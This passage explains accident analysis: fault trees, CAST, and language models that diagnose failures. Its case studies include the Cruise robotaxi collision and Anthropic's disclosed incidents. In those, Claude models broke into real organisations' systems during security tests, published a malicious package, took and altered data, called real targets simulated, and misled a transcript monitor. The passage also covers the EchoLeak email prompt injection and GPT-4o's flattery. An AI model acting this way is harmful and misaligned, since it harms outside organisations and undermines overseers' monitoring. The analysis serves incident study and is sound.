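This search would have missed the problem in the hospital because it finds only causes that defeat every layer at once. In the engineer's cut set {*R*, *C*, *W*}, the first two events depend on the ward record, but the scan depends on the wristband, so the three have no label in common. The shared cause defeated only one of the two layers, but that made this route to failure ten times more likely. An analyst should look at any label that two events in a cut set share.

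NASA's handbook advises developing a fault tree far enough to expose the dependencies between parts, but no further than the data allow. According to the handbook, trees in practice are more often too deep than too shallow. In this example, however, a tree that ended at "the checker misses the error" would be too shallow, because the dependency is one level below.

### Which events matter most

**Fussell–Vesely importance** measures how much of the risk involves a particular event. It is the total probability of the minimal cut sets that contain the event, divided by the probability of the top event. For the out-of-date record, this is 0.0001 / 0.000105, or 95%.

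| Event | Importance | Importance with an independent checker |
|---|---|---|
| *R*: out-of-date record | 95% | 67% |
| *M*: misreading | 5% | 33% |
| *C*: checker misses the error | 5% | 100% |
| *W*: scan fails to stop the robot | 100% | 100% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one failure involves several events. Each is roughly the probability that the event contributed, given that the failure occurred. When the nurse on Ward B calls, an investigator should be 95% confident that the record was out of date, even before opening a log.

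The engineer's mistake matters more here than it did for the total. A checker that caught every misreading would prevent only 5% of misplaced trays, but she would probably try to improve the checker first, because in her tree every misplaced tray involves a lapse by the checker.

Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the top event's probability. Basic events often differ so much in importance that ranking them does not require precise data.

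### Explaining a robot's failure to a helper

A robot can also use a fault tree to explain its failures to someone nearby. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested this with a simulated robot that moved objects such as milk cartons from a dining table to a kitchen counter.

In one study, a fault tree divided a robot's failures into six causes, each with its own remedy. The robot's software recorded only which action had failed, but a helper also needs to know why. For example, if the robot could not detect an object, the object might be missing or hidden behind something else. Every failure in the study had exactly one cause, so the tree did not have to handle combinations of causes.

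Das and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who made no mistakes in the first round. The other 70 watched six failures without any explanation and then twelve more. In the second round, one group still got no explanation, and four groups got different kinds:

- the action that failed
- the failed action and the reason, such as "the object is hidden from view"
- the failed action and the last action that succeeded
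- all three

After each failure, participants chose a cause and a remedy, and the researchers measured how much their scores improved between rounds. People who heard the reason improved more at identifying the cause than people who heard nothing (*p* = 0.0012) or heard only about actions (*p* = 0.014). Mentioning the last successful action also helped participants identify the cause. The results for choosing a remedy were weaker. Explanations with all three elements did best overall.

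Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write such explanations from the robot's state. They trained it on kitchen scenes and tested it in a simulated office, where on average it produced exactly the right sentence about 82% of the time. In a second study with 41 people, its explanations helped about as much as ones written by hand. That result is tentative because each group had only 12 to 15 people, so the study could have missed a real difference. The researchers had also picked the best of ten trained versions of the network based on those same office scenes.

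### Language models that diagnose from a fault tree

JFTA-Bench tests whether a language model can use a fault tree to diagnose a problem by questioning a user. Wang and colleagues built the test from 126 trees, averaging 140 nodes each, in fields such as aerospace and energy. Another language model played the user and gave vague answers, as a customer might. Partway through, the user took back an earlier statement, and the model being tested had to return to that point and continue from the corrected answer. It passed only if it found exactly the right set of faults. The average case took about 40 turns.

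The table shows the percentage of cases that each model solved, by the number of faults in the case.

| Model | 1–2 faults | 3–4 faults | 5 or more | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 50.0 | 43.7 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 | 56.6 | 50.8 | 43.7 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.7 | 37.9 | 31.0 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.4 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 29.0 |

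The top two models differ by only three of the 372 sampled cases, so the gap between them means little. All five models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

The kinds of mistake may stay relevant longer than the scores. For four of the five models, most or nearly half of the errors were in planning. Typically, a model asked again about something the user had already answered. Often it had already worked out in its written reasoning whether the fault was present, but it did not move on. Models also confused what the user had said before the correction with what came after. Misunderstanding the tree's structure was less common, at 7% to 16% of errors. The models could mostly read a fault tree but had trouble keeping track of a long investigation.

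They also had a lot of help in the test because the tree always contained the answer, which isn't guaranteed when someone investigates a real failure.

### Language models that draft fault trees

Drawing a fault tree by hand takes a long time, so engineers have tried using language models instead. There is little published evidence on how well this works, and the earliest attempts went badly. In *FTA generation using GenAI with an Autonomy sensor Usecase* (2024), engineers asked chatbots to produce a fault tree for a lidar, the laser scanner on a self-driving car. Gemini first gave links to research, then a generic tree that did not mention lidar. ChatGPT's first diagram covered the lidar but lacked standard gates.

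In *Impact of Generative AI (Large Language Models) on the PRA model construction* (2024), an engineer asked Microsoft Copilot for the fault tree of a system that works as long as any two of its three components, *A*, *B* and *C*, work. The system fails when any two components fail, so its cut sets are {*A*, *B*}, {*A*, *C*} and {*B*, *C*}. Copilot's tree looked plausible but left out {*B*, *C*}. If the three components are equally reliable, the tree understates the risk by a third.

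Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*, list the problems that arise when a model drafts a tree directly from a system description. The model may omit components, call one component by different names, or describe failures in non-standard terms. Inconsistent names are especially dangerous because they can hide a shared cause, a problem NASA's handbook warns about. Kim and colleagues propose that the model first fill in a structured list of functions, systems, components and ways to fail. An analyst corrects the list, and fixed rules then convert it into a tree.

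Kim and colleagues also propose scoring a draft tree by comparing its minimal cut sets with those of an expert's tree, since two trees can look different and mean the same thing. Precision is the share of the draft's cut sets that are correct, and recall is the share of the expert's cut sets that the draft contains. Copilot's tree would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%. Kim and colleagues have not yet reported scores for their own system.

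A fault tree with a good score might still contain a serious error, because the method counts cut sets without weighting them by probability. Kim and colleagues also measure how close a wrong cut set is to the right one, by dividing the number of events the two share by the number of distinct events across both. The engineer's {*R*, *C*, *W*} scores two-thirds against the correct {*R*, *W*}, so it looks nearly right, but its probability is a tenth of the correct value.

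For now, it makes sense for a model to draft a fault tree and an expert to check it. Wang and colleagues made most of their trees this way. Experts wrote three as examples, language models drafted the rest, and experts reviewed the drafts.

### Where fault trees fall short

A fault tree covers only the failures that the analyst considers credible, as Vesely and colleagues point out, so it omits any cause that nobody thought of. The delivery tree, for example, has no branch for a patient who changes wards between 10:40, when the planner looks her up, and 10:50, when the robot arrives. The record could be correct at the time of the lookup, and the planner and checker could both work correctly, but the tray could still end up on the wrong ward. The figure of 0.000105 doesn't include such deliveries, and the omission can't be detected from the calculation.

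Ordinary gates also ignore the order of events. If a patient moves after the hourly update, the record is left wrong, but if the update comes after the move, it corrects the record. The delivery tree avoids the problem by treating the whole sequence as one event, "the record is out of date". Another option is the PRIORITY AND gate, whose output occurs only if its inputs occur in a set order. Vesely and colleagues found that analysts seldom needed it, but they worked mainly with pumps, valves and switches. Order matters much more often in an agent's run, where each step builds on the ones before.

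A fault tree cannot represent a loop, because no event in the tree can be among its own causes. An agent may, for example, write a wrong note to its memory, read the note back and make a further mistake because of it. To draw the tree, the analyst has to cut the loop somewhere, and may leave out the process that made the error grow.

To estimate the probabilities for hardware, analysts often assume a constant failure rate *λ*, which gives a probability of 1 − *e*^(−*λt*) of failing within time *t*, or about *λt* when *λt* is small. Tables list typical rates for motors, valves and relays. A table could not give a lasting rate for a planner misreading a ward record, because that rate depends on the wording of the entries and can change whenever someone edits the prompt or updates the model. An engineer can measure the rate, but the process is slow. To be 95% confident that the rate is below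 0.001, the engineer would need about 3,000 representative lookups in a row without a misreading.

Human error is a closer comparison. According to NASA's handbook, analysts generally leave out "errors of commission", in which someone does something inappropriate rather than omitting a step, because there is no clear limit to what a person might do. There is also no clear limit to what a language model that can call tools might do, so nobody can complete a list of its possible errors, such as "misreads the record".

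Even when a number is uncertain, an analyst can try a high and a low value to see how much the result changes. The planner's misreading rate is the least certain number in the tree, but it has little effect on the result. If it were ten times higher, at 0.01, the probability of a misplaced tray would rise from 0.000105 to 0.00015. If it were ten times lower, the probability would be about 0.0001. By contrast, the probability rises in proportion to the scan's failure rate, so the hospital should find out how often staff actually scan the wristband.

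Partial causes, such as the ambiguous customer record suspected in the refund case, are also hard to represent, because a plain AND or OR gate can't show that a cause only makes an effect more likely. An INHIBIT gate can record how often an effect follows from one cause. For more complicated cases, an analyst who has the probabilities can convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. *Survey on Models and Techniques for Root-Cause Analysis* (Solé, Muntés-Mulero and colleagues, 2017) describes such conversions. It also notes that models built by experts tend to be accurate but slow to produce, which can make them impractical for a system that changes quickly. A fault tree may therefore be hard to keep current for an agent whose prompt changes every week.

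The hardest accidents to find are those in which every part does its job. Vesely and colleagues give an example from the American Civil War. General Beauregard sent an officer a message, then two amended versions as the situation changed, each with a different rider. All three riders did their job and arrived, but in the wrong order, which affected the battle. Similarly, the ward record updated on the hour, as its designers intended. A fault tree can include such an event, but an analyst who goes through the parts asking how each could break is unlikely to think of it. Finding such accidents requires examining how the parts work together.

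## Tracing a failure to system design and organisation

In *Engineering a Safer World*, MIT engineer Nancy Leveson presents a theory of accidents that includes those where every part does its job. She treats safety as a problem of control. The system's behaviour has to stay within certain limits, which she calls **safety constraints**, and an accident happens when nothing enforces a constraint that mattered. Control can be lost because a part breaks, but also because an instruction arrives late, nobody wrote a necessary rule, or two teams each assume the other is checking.

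*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) argues that fault trees and similar tools rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. A presentation on the website of SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, uses smoking to illustrate the problem. Some smokers never get lung cancer and some people who get it never smoked, so smoking does not count as a cause under a strict test of necessary and sufficient causes. Similarly, a tight deadline or a vague policy can make many failures more likely, but an investigator who applies the strict test to one accident will probably rule it out as a cause.

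In Leveson's theory, a **controller** is any person, program or organisation that gives instructions to keep a process within its limits. Each controller has a **process model**, which is its information about the current state of whatever it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. Controllers form a hierarchy, the **control structure**, in which instructions pass down and feedback passes up. Many accidents happen because a controller acts sensibly on a process model that is wrong. The hospital robot's planner did this when it sent the tray to Ward A.

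### CAST, worked on the delivery robot

Leveson's method for investigating accidents is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. It has five steps.

The investigator first names the hazard and the constraint that should have prevented it. In the hospital, the hazard is a tray of medicine within the wrong patient's reach. The constraint is that the robot must not release a tray until something has confirmed that the right patient is there. Nothing enforced this constraint. The plan checker compared the plan with the ward record, which is only evidence of where the patient is.

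Next, the investigator draws the control structure. The robot's manufacturer designed the checker. The hospital's managers decide how often the record updates and whether staff must scan wristbands. Ward staff move patients and receive trays, and the planner and checker direct the robot.

The third step is to ask what information each controller had and why its action seemed right at the time. This guards against hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that people should have seen the accident coming.

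| Controller | Information it had | Why the action seemed right |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | An entry listing the patient on Ward A | It had no other source |
| Plan checker | The same entry | The plan matched the entry |
| Ward A staff | A robot bringing a tray | The rules made the scan optional |
| Hospital managers | Software that closed the task as delivered | Nothing showed that deliveries were going wrong |
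| Manufacturer | Unknown until the investigator asks | Unknown until the investigator asks |

In the fourth step, the investigator looks for flaws in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or a slow drift towards risk. The manufacturer may have given the checker only one source because it expected staff to scan every wristband, while the hospital may have made the scan optional because it trusted the checker. Staff may also have scanned every tray at first and stopped after months without a mistake. These are guesses, but the investigator can use them to decide whom to interview.

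Finally, the investigator makes recommendations and assigns each to a controller that can carry it out. CAST gives the rule for closing tasks more weight than the five whys does, because the managers have no reason to change anything else as long as the software counts misplaced trays as delivered.

MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against "root cause seduction", in which assuming that an accident has a root cause gives an organisation an illusion of control, and it fixes symptoms and then has the same accident again. This is a good argument against looking for one root cause, but a weaker one against looking for several, which CAST does without calling them root causes.

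### A framework for incidents with AI agents

CAST gives no list of what to look for inside a language-model agent. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, provide one, adapted from methods that aviation and other industries use to study human error. They sort causes into three classes:

- **System factors** stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
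- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use, and concern the task, the tools and the information available.
- **Cognitive errors** are flaws in what the agent does. It may overlook an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. The term does not imply a human-like mind.

The first two classes lead to the third, which is closest to the harm. In the hospital, the out-of-date entry is a contextual factor and the checker's reliance on it is a system factor. The planner drew a conclusion from misleading information, which Ezell and colleagues list as an error of understanding. An investigator who stopped at that label would blame the planner, the only component that could not have done better.

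Even the developer can find it hard to identify a system factor. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, which then began to flatter users. OpenAI suspected that the problem came from a combination of changes to the model's training that had each looked beneficial alone.

Investigators need three kinds of information to test such explanations. Activity logs should cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's written reasoning. System documentation should include the exact version, the settings and a log of changes. A serious case may also require access to the model itself. Information about tools should cover what each tool could do, what the agent asked of it, and its state before and after.

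Outsiders seldom have any of this information. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by hiding instructions in an email. From public information, they could suggest a factor in each class. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, two errors that may need different fixes.

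The framework's classes go back as far as the developer's design choices, but none covers the budgets, deadlines or contracts behind those choices. An investigator can use the framework to decide what information to collect about the agent, and CAST to decide whom to question about the organisation.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries.

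Two outside reviews followed. The engineering consultancy Exponent studied the car, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel studied what the company had told regulators. Cruise (2024) released the law firm's report with a redacted copy of Exponent's as an appendix.

Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the first collision, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, Smart Cities Dive reported. Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors after the collision that made the car move again instead of making an emergency stop. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of it had struck her, and had its own position wrong.

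In Leveson's terms, the car's process model was wrong on three points. If the model had been right, pulling over would have been reasonable, because it clears the road after a minor bump. A CAST analyst would also ask which constraint was missing. An obvious candidate is requiring a car that has hit something to stay still until it has confirmed that nobody is under it. Under that constraint, the car would have stayed where it was when it failed to find the woman.

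Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Much of its report concerns how slowly information moved through the company that night:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | The collision |
| 12:53 a.m. | Cruise issues a press release that omits the dragging, which its authors do not know about |
| 2:14 a.m. | The car's full video becomes available, but no one receives an alert |
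| 2:23 a.m. | Photographs from the scene, some showing how far the car moved, are in the incident database |
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer describes the dragging in the company's emergency chat channel |
| 6:28 a.m. | The alert about the video goes out, after the rest of the car's data has uploaded |

By the time Cruise met officials later that day, its leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. The company planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permit, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency.

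The law firm found no evidence that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a misunderstanding of a regulated company's obligations to the public. Senior staff had focused on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the first collision. In a control structure, the regulator sits above the company and depends on it for feedback. Such an omission is therefore a safety problem as well as a legal one, because a regulator that thinks the car simply stopped has no reason to take it off the road.

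Exponent explained what the software got wrong. The law firm Quinn Emanuel explained how managers handled the aftermath, but expressly excluded Cruise's safety processes from its review. Cruise recalled its cars, but the published findings do not explain how the company came to approve software that could move a car after a collision without knowing where the victim was. An analyst using CAST would spend most of the effort on that question. Part of the answer may be a lack of feedback, since Cruise said its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian.

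Who conducted the investigations also matters. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors, did not interview any regulators, and could not establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. Stanford CIS (2024), a technology law centre, noted that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that its analysis was heavily redacted.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Each test required the model to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models had an internet connection during the tests, although they were not supposed to have one.

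| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took user data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and altered records in at least one run | Real, but part of the exercise |
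| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered one firm's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into a third party's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the misconfiguration, an open connection, to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments. Neither company knew the connection was open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and had generally run automated reviews after the fact on only a sample of transcripts.

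Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside systems during Irregular's tests, and that the firm called it "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". This is a common-cause failure across three companies, and an investigator who looked at only one of them could have mistaken it for an error confined to that company.

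The operators told the models in their prompts that there was no internet access, and did not specify which systems were off limits. A model that reached a real company's website had therefore been told, falsely, that this was impossible. Anthropic now wants prompts to give limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction still applies when someone has misconfigured the environment and a description of it would be false.

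The tests also gave some models no legitimate way to finish. The environment shut down the internal research model's target after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, then tried eight times to abandon the task, but the quit command did not work. When Anthropic reran the internal model from the point where its target disappeared and gave it a way to quit, the model quit within four turns every time.

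In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to behave as intended. Anthropic reasoned that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its diagnosis. It said it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed, and it now also blamed biased reasoning and recklessness.

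Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified such signs in only 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of a simulation in 72% and did not address whether the system was real in the rest.

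The researchers also used counterfactual replay: restoring a run to an earlier state, changing one thing and running it forward. They added stronger signs that the internet was real just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The model then said in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by that route.

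Opus 4.7, by contrast, already described the company as real in its reasoning, and further evidence of this made no difference to its behaviour. Teaching a model to recognise real systems would therefore not have prevented this incident. Telling the model that access was prohibited did change its behaviour. It acted against the real site in 69% of unmodified replays, in 23% when a notice on the site prohibited access, and in none when the operator prohibited it.

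In July, Anthropic found it somewhat encouraging that the internal research model, its most recent, had stopped on its own. Replays from the moment it stopped suggest this was partly luck, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of them.

Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause. By the definition used for the delivery robot, the proximate cause is the model's action against a real system, and the open connection is an earlier condition that made it possible. The choice of label affects whether the investigation goes on to examine the model.

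Anthropic later examined how it had trained Mythos 5 and found no single root cause, but it did find a decision that it now regrets. It had trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and one without them, and it released the version without them. At the time, the released version scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, staff found it much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made models lazy. In a later experiment, a version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, against 4.1 for the released model. This explanation fits the third step of CAST because it shows why a mistaken decision looked sound. Better feedback might have changed the decision, but Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave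 mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor, another language model that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. Mythos 5 had called everything a simulation in its reasoning, and the monitor accepted this, just as the hospital's plan checker accepted the record that had misled the planner.

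The account is incomplete. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the fourth incident, which the company has studied less closely than the others. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents of similar severity. Anthropic was also investigating itself, though it has engaged METR, an independent evaluator, to examine all four incidents. Irregular would not give Martin details of its inquiry, so a CAST analyst could not yet say what the supplier knew or why its configuration seemed right.

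### Speed, judgement and responsibility

Investigations this broad are slow. Quinn Emanuel took three months, and Anthropic's revised diagnosis came about six weeks after its first. But an organisation can contain a problem before it understands the causes. Anthropic stopped all its security tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Its quick diagnosis caused trouble, because the company had to correct it. A full analysis of a minor failure would waste effort, and the Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) advises operators to set clear priorities for which incidents and near misses to investigate. A robot that gets stuck in a corridor probably needs only a few why-questions, while a tray of medicine left beside the wrong patient deserves a fuller investigation, even if nobody took any.

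The results also depend on the analyst. CAST has no equivalent of the sufficiency test in why–because analysis, so a reviewer has no fixed rule for showing that an analysis is incomplete. An analyst who leaves a supplier out of the control structure will not find fault with the supplier. People can disagree even when they have the same evidence, as Anthropic's researchers sometimes did about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

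The SINTEF presentation's reply is to judge an accident model by how useful its explanation is for prevention, not by whether it is right or wrong. This test is reasonable when two sound analyses emphasise different causes. It does not help against an analyst who omits an inconvenient controller, since the remaining recommendations may still be useful. Publishing the control structure would help more, because outsiders could then see which controllers are missing.

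The most troubling objection to systemic analysis is that if everyone contributed to an accident, nobody may have to answer for it. It is not obvious who is responsible for a "misunderstanding" between two companies, and Martin reported that questions of legal liability for the Irregular incidents remained open. Defenders can reply that explaining an accident and assigning liability are separate tasks, which is why the IEC's standard leaves liability out. CAST also gives each controller its own responsibilities, so a good analysis should produce a longer list of people with something to fix. Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone, but that does not settle who pays for the damage.

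The report on Cruise identified many organisational causes, but individuals still lost their positions. The chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). They left before the report was public, although Quinn Emanuel had been briefing the boards while it worked on the report. Dismissals can also leave the system unchanged. New executives would still have received the alert about the full video four hours late until someone changed the software that sent it.

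## Diagnosing robot failures from sensors, video and configuration

An inquiry into an organisation still needs an account of what the machine did. A team of engineers supplied one in the Cruise case, but it is impractical to commission a report on every minor failure, such as a robot arm dropping a cup. Researchers have therefore built software that diagnoses failures from a robot's own records.

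Software that analyzes robot failures can do four different jobs, which papers often group together as "diagnosis". *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that shows how they differ. The robot's gripper opened too early at 13.7 seconds, while the scene still looked normal. A spill became visible at 16.4 seconds, and the robot carried on with its task.

| Task | Question | Answer for this run | Useful signals |
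|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Did the run fail? | Yes | Camera images, especially the last ones |
| Type | What kind of error was it? | The gripper opened too early | Video, read beside the instruction |
| Onset | When did it begin? | At 13.7 seconds | Gripper and arm positions over time |
| Cause | Why did it happen? | Unknown | Settings, hardware checks, the policy and its training data |

The **policy** is the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, neural networks that produce movements from camera images and a written instruction.

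Even detection depends on having the right signal. The hospital robot's own readings gave no sign of its failure.

### Learning to diagnose from video

REFLECT (2023) used video, sound and readings from the robot's joints to explain in words what had gone wrong and when. It had 130 examples, according to *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026). AHA (2024) had 49,000, which its developers made by disturbing successful runs in a simulator. They trained a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to judge whether a step had succeeded and to explain any failure.

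Skill in diagnosing failures, when learned in a simulator, transferred poorly to real robots. AHA's published score on the RoboFail set of failures was 64%, while *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) reported 80% for GPT-4o, a general model with no special training on robot failures.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, collected failures on a real two-armed robot instead. Their dataset, ViFailback, has 5,202 recorded runs, 4,545 of them failures, with 58,128 questions and answers. Annotators marked the moment of failure and drew symbols on the video, such as an arrow for the direction in which the gripper should have moved. A language model turned these marks into written explanations, which people then corrected. Each failure belongs to one of four types:

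- a planning error, such as the wrong object or a missing step
- a gripper in the wrong position or at the wrong angle
- a gripper that opens or closes wrongly
- interference by a person

Zeng and colleagues used this material to train a model, ViFailback-8B, and tested it on 500 other runs. Among the general models from 2025, the best detected failures 94% of the time, but none identified the right moment in more than 48% of cases or the right type in more than 68%. ViFailback-8B scored 98% for detection, 93% for the moment and 91% for the type. The test was fairly easy for it because its training covered 95 of the dataset's 100 tasks, so at least 17 of the 22 tasks in the test had appeared in training.

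Zeng and colleagues then had ViFailback-8B supervise a real robot running π0.5, a vision-language-action model. When ViFailback-8B detected a failure, it sent a correction, such as an arrow drawn on the camera image. Over 63 attempts at three new tasks, success rose from 52% to 73% with a policy trained to follow the symbols, and from 51% to 75% when a separate controller carried out the corrections. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the diagnosis, because the unsupervised robot got no help, not even a signal to try again.

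Pacaud and colleagues trained Guardian on failures they created by altering successful examples. In a simulator, they changed the robot's movements so that, for instance, the gripper never closed or missed the object. They could not alter recordings of real robots this way, so they changed the accompanying instructions. A recording of a robot picking up a spoon becomes a failure if the instruction asks for a cup. They also replaced some final images with the starting image, as if the robot had done nothing, and added errors to written plans by swapping, deleting or inserting steps. The resulting dataset has more than 36,000 examples, about half of them successes.

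Some researchers avoided generating fake images because current generators are unreliable about physics. Li and colleagues instead generated videos of failures and used automatic checks to discard implausible ones. A model trained on the remaining videos achieved a 46% recovery rate on a real robot.

Guardian checks a plan against the opening image, and checks each finished step by comparing images from before and after it. On three sets of real recordings it had not trained on, it judged 77% to 86% of finished steps correctly, compared with 77% to 80% for GPT-4o. These scores don't measure whether the reasons given for the judgments were correct.

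The tests on a real robot arm are more informative, because Pacaud and colleagues included a checker without the special training. The robot could retry up to three times when its checker reported a failure. The table gives the combined results for three tasks.

| Checker | Successes in 60 normal runs | Successes in 60 runs that a person disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| Same base model, no training on failures | 28 | 25 |
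| Trained on failures, verdict only | 41 | 33 |
| Guardian, which also writes out its reasoning | 44 | 38 |

The untrained checker made normal runs worse because it misclassified successes as failures and interrupted them. In disturbed runs, it still accounted for 16 of Guardian's 29 extra successes. Much of the benefit in those runs therefore came from having any checker that could trigger a retry.

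### Finding when a failure began

ProTracer works after the run has ended. Dong and colleagues define the onset of a failure as the earliest moment at which the robot leaves every workable route to finishing the task and never returns, so a missed grasp followed by a successful one does not count. The system uses video, the instruction, and the robot's record of its arm positions and gripper opening, but no force readings.

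First, the software reduces each arm's record to two simple signals. One gives whether the gripper is opening, closing or still, and the other whether the arm is moving. It then cuts the recording into phases in which these signals stay nearly constant. The cost of treating the stretch from time *s* to time *e* as one phase is

*C*(*s*, *e*) = sum over signals of the number of moments that differ from the signal's most common value.

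Suppose the gripper is still for seven moments and then opens for three. Treating all ten moments as one phase gives an error of 3. A cut where the gripper starts to open reduces the error to 0, so that cut is useful. The software removes the least useful cuts until a set number of phases remains.

Next, the method takes camera images at the cuts, and a vision-language model describes them. Fixed rules turn the readings between the cuts into sentences about what the gripper and arm did. The model then reads both sets of descriptions with a list of failure types, and outputs a verdict, a failure type, an onset time and an explanation.

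Dong and colleagues also built a benchmark called FailTime. Its short runs come from ViFailback's data and average 12 seconds. Its 100 long runs use other robots and scenes and average 54 seconds. The table gives percentages.

| System | Failure detected, short runs | Type correct, short runs | Onset within 0.5 s, short runs | Onset within 0.5 s, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video only | 95.8 | 49.5 | 27.8 | 8.8 |
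| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video and raw readings | 98.2 | 60.3 | 48.0 | 24.6 |
| ViFailback-8B | 97.8 | 57.6 | 46.1 | 5.3 |
| ProTracer, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 40.4 |

Detecting failures in short runs is nearly solved, but finding when a failure begins is still hard. ViFailback-8B, which was trained on similar short runs, almost never found the start of the failure in the long ones.

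Removing ProTracer's inputs one at a time shows what each is needed for. Without the arm and gripper readings, its score for identifying when a failure began fell from 71% to 31% on short runs, but it still judged 98% of outcomes correctly. Without video, its score for identifying the type of failure fell from 73% to 15%. The readings show when something changed, but video is needed to tell what the change did to the objects.

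The first alarm from a detector that runs during the task is a poor estimate of a failure's onset. Dong and colleagues tested four such detectors. Three learned only from successful runs, and their alarms fell within half a second of the onset in under 2% of failures. The fourth learned from labelled onsets, and its alarms were that close in 19% of failures. A live detector can't use later data to check whether the robot recovers from a wobble, so its alarm comes too early or too late.

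Live detectors, by contrast, are meant to stop the robot while failure can still be prevented. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested whether alarms came before a "point of no return", after which runs restarted from saved simulator states almost always failed. A sensitive alarm came in time for 88% of failures but also went off in 64% of successful runs. A stricter one reduced false alarms to 14% of successful runs but caught only 33% of failures in time.

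The onset can come after the problem began. If a robot keeps trying a grasp that cannot work, FailTime's rules put the onset at the moment a time limit runs out, although the angle was wrong from the first attempt. The onset also may not be the decisive step, since nobody has corrected the robot's action at that moment and checked that the run would then succeed. Dong and colleagues did not test whether knowing the onset helps a robot do better.

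### Causes that sensors can and cannot separate

A badly placed sensor can lead to the wrong repair. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) studied this problem in *Which Hand Was Late?*, using two simulated arms at a locked door. One hand turns a key and the other pushes, and the door opens only if the push is strong enough and comes while the key is turned. The simulator records what each hand did and how much force the lock needed, so annotators don't have to guess the cause from video.

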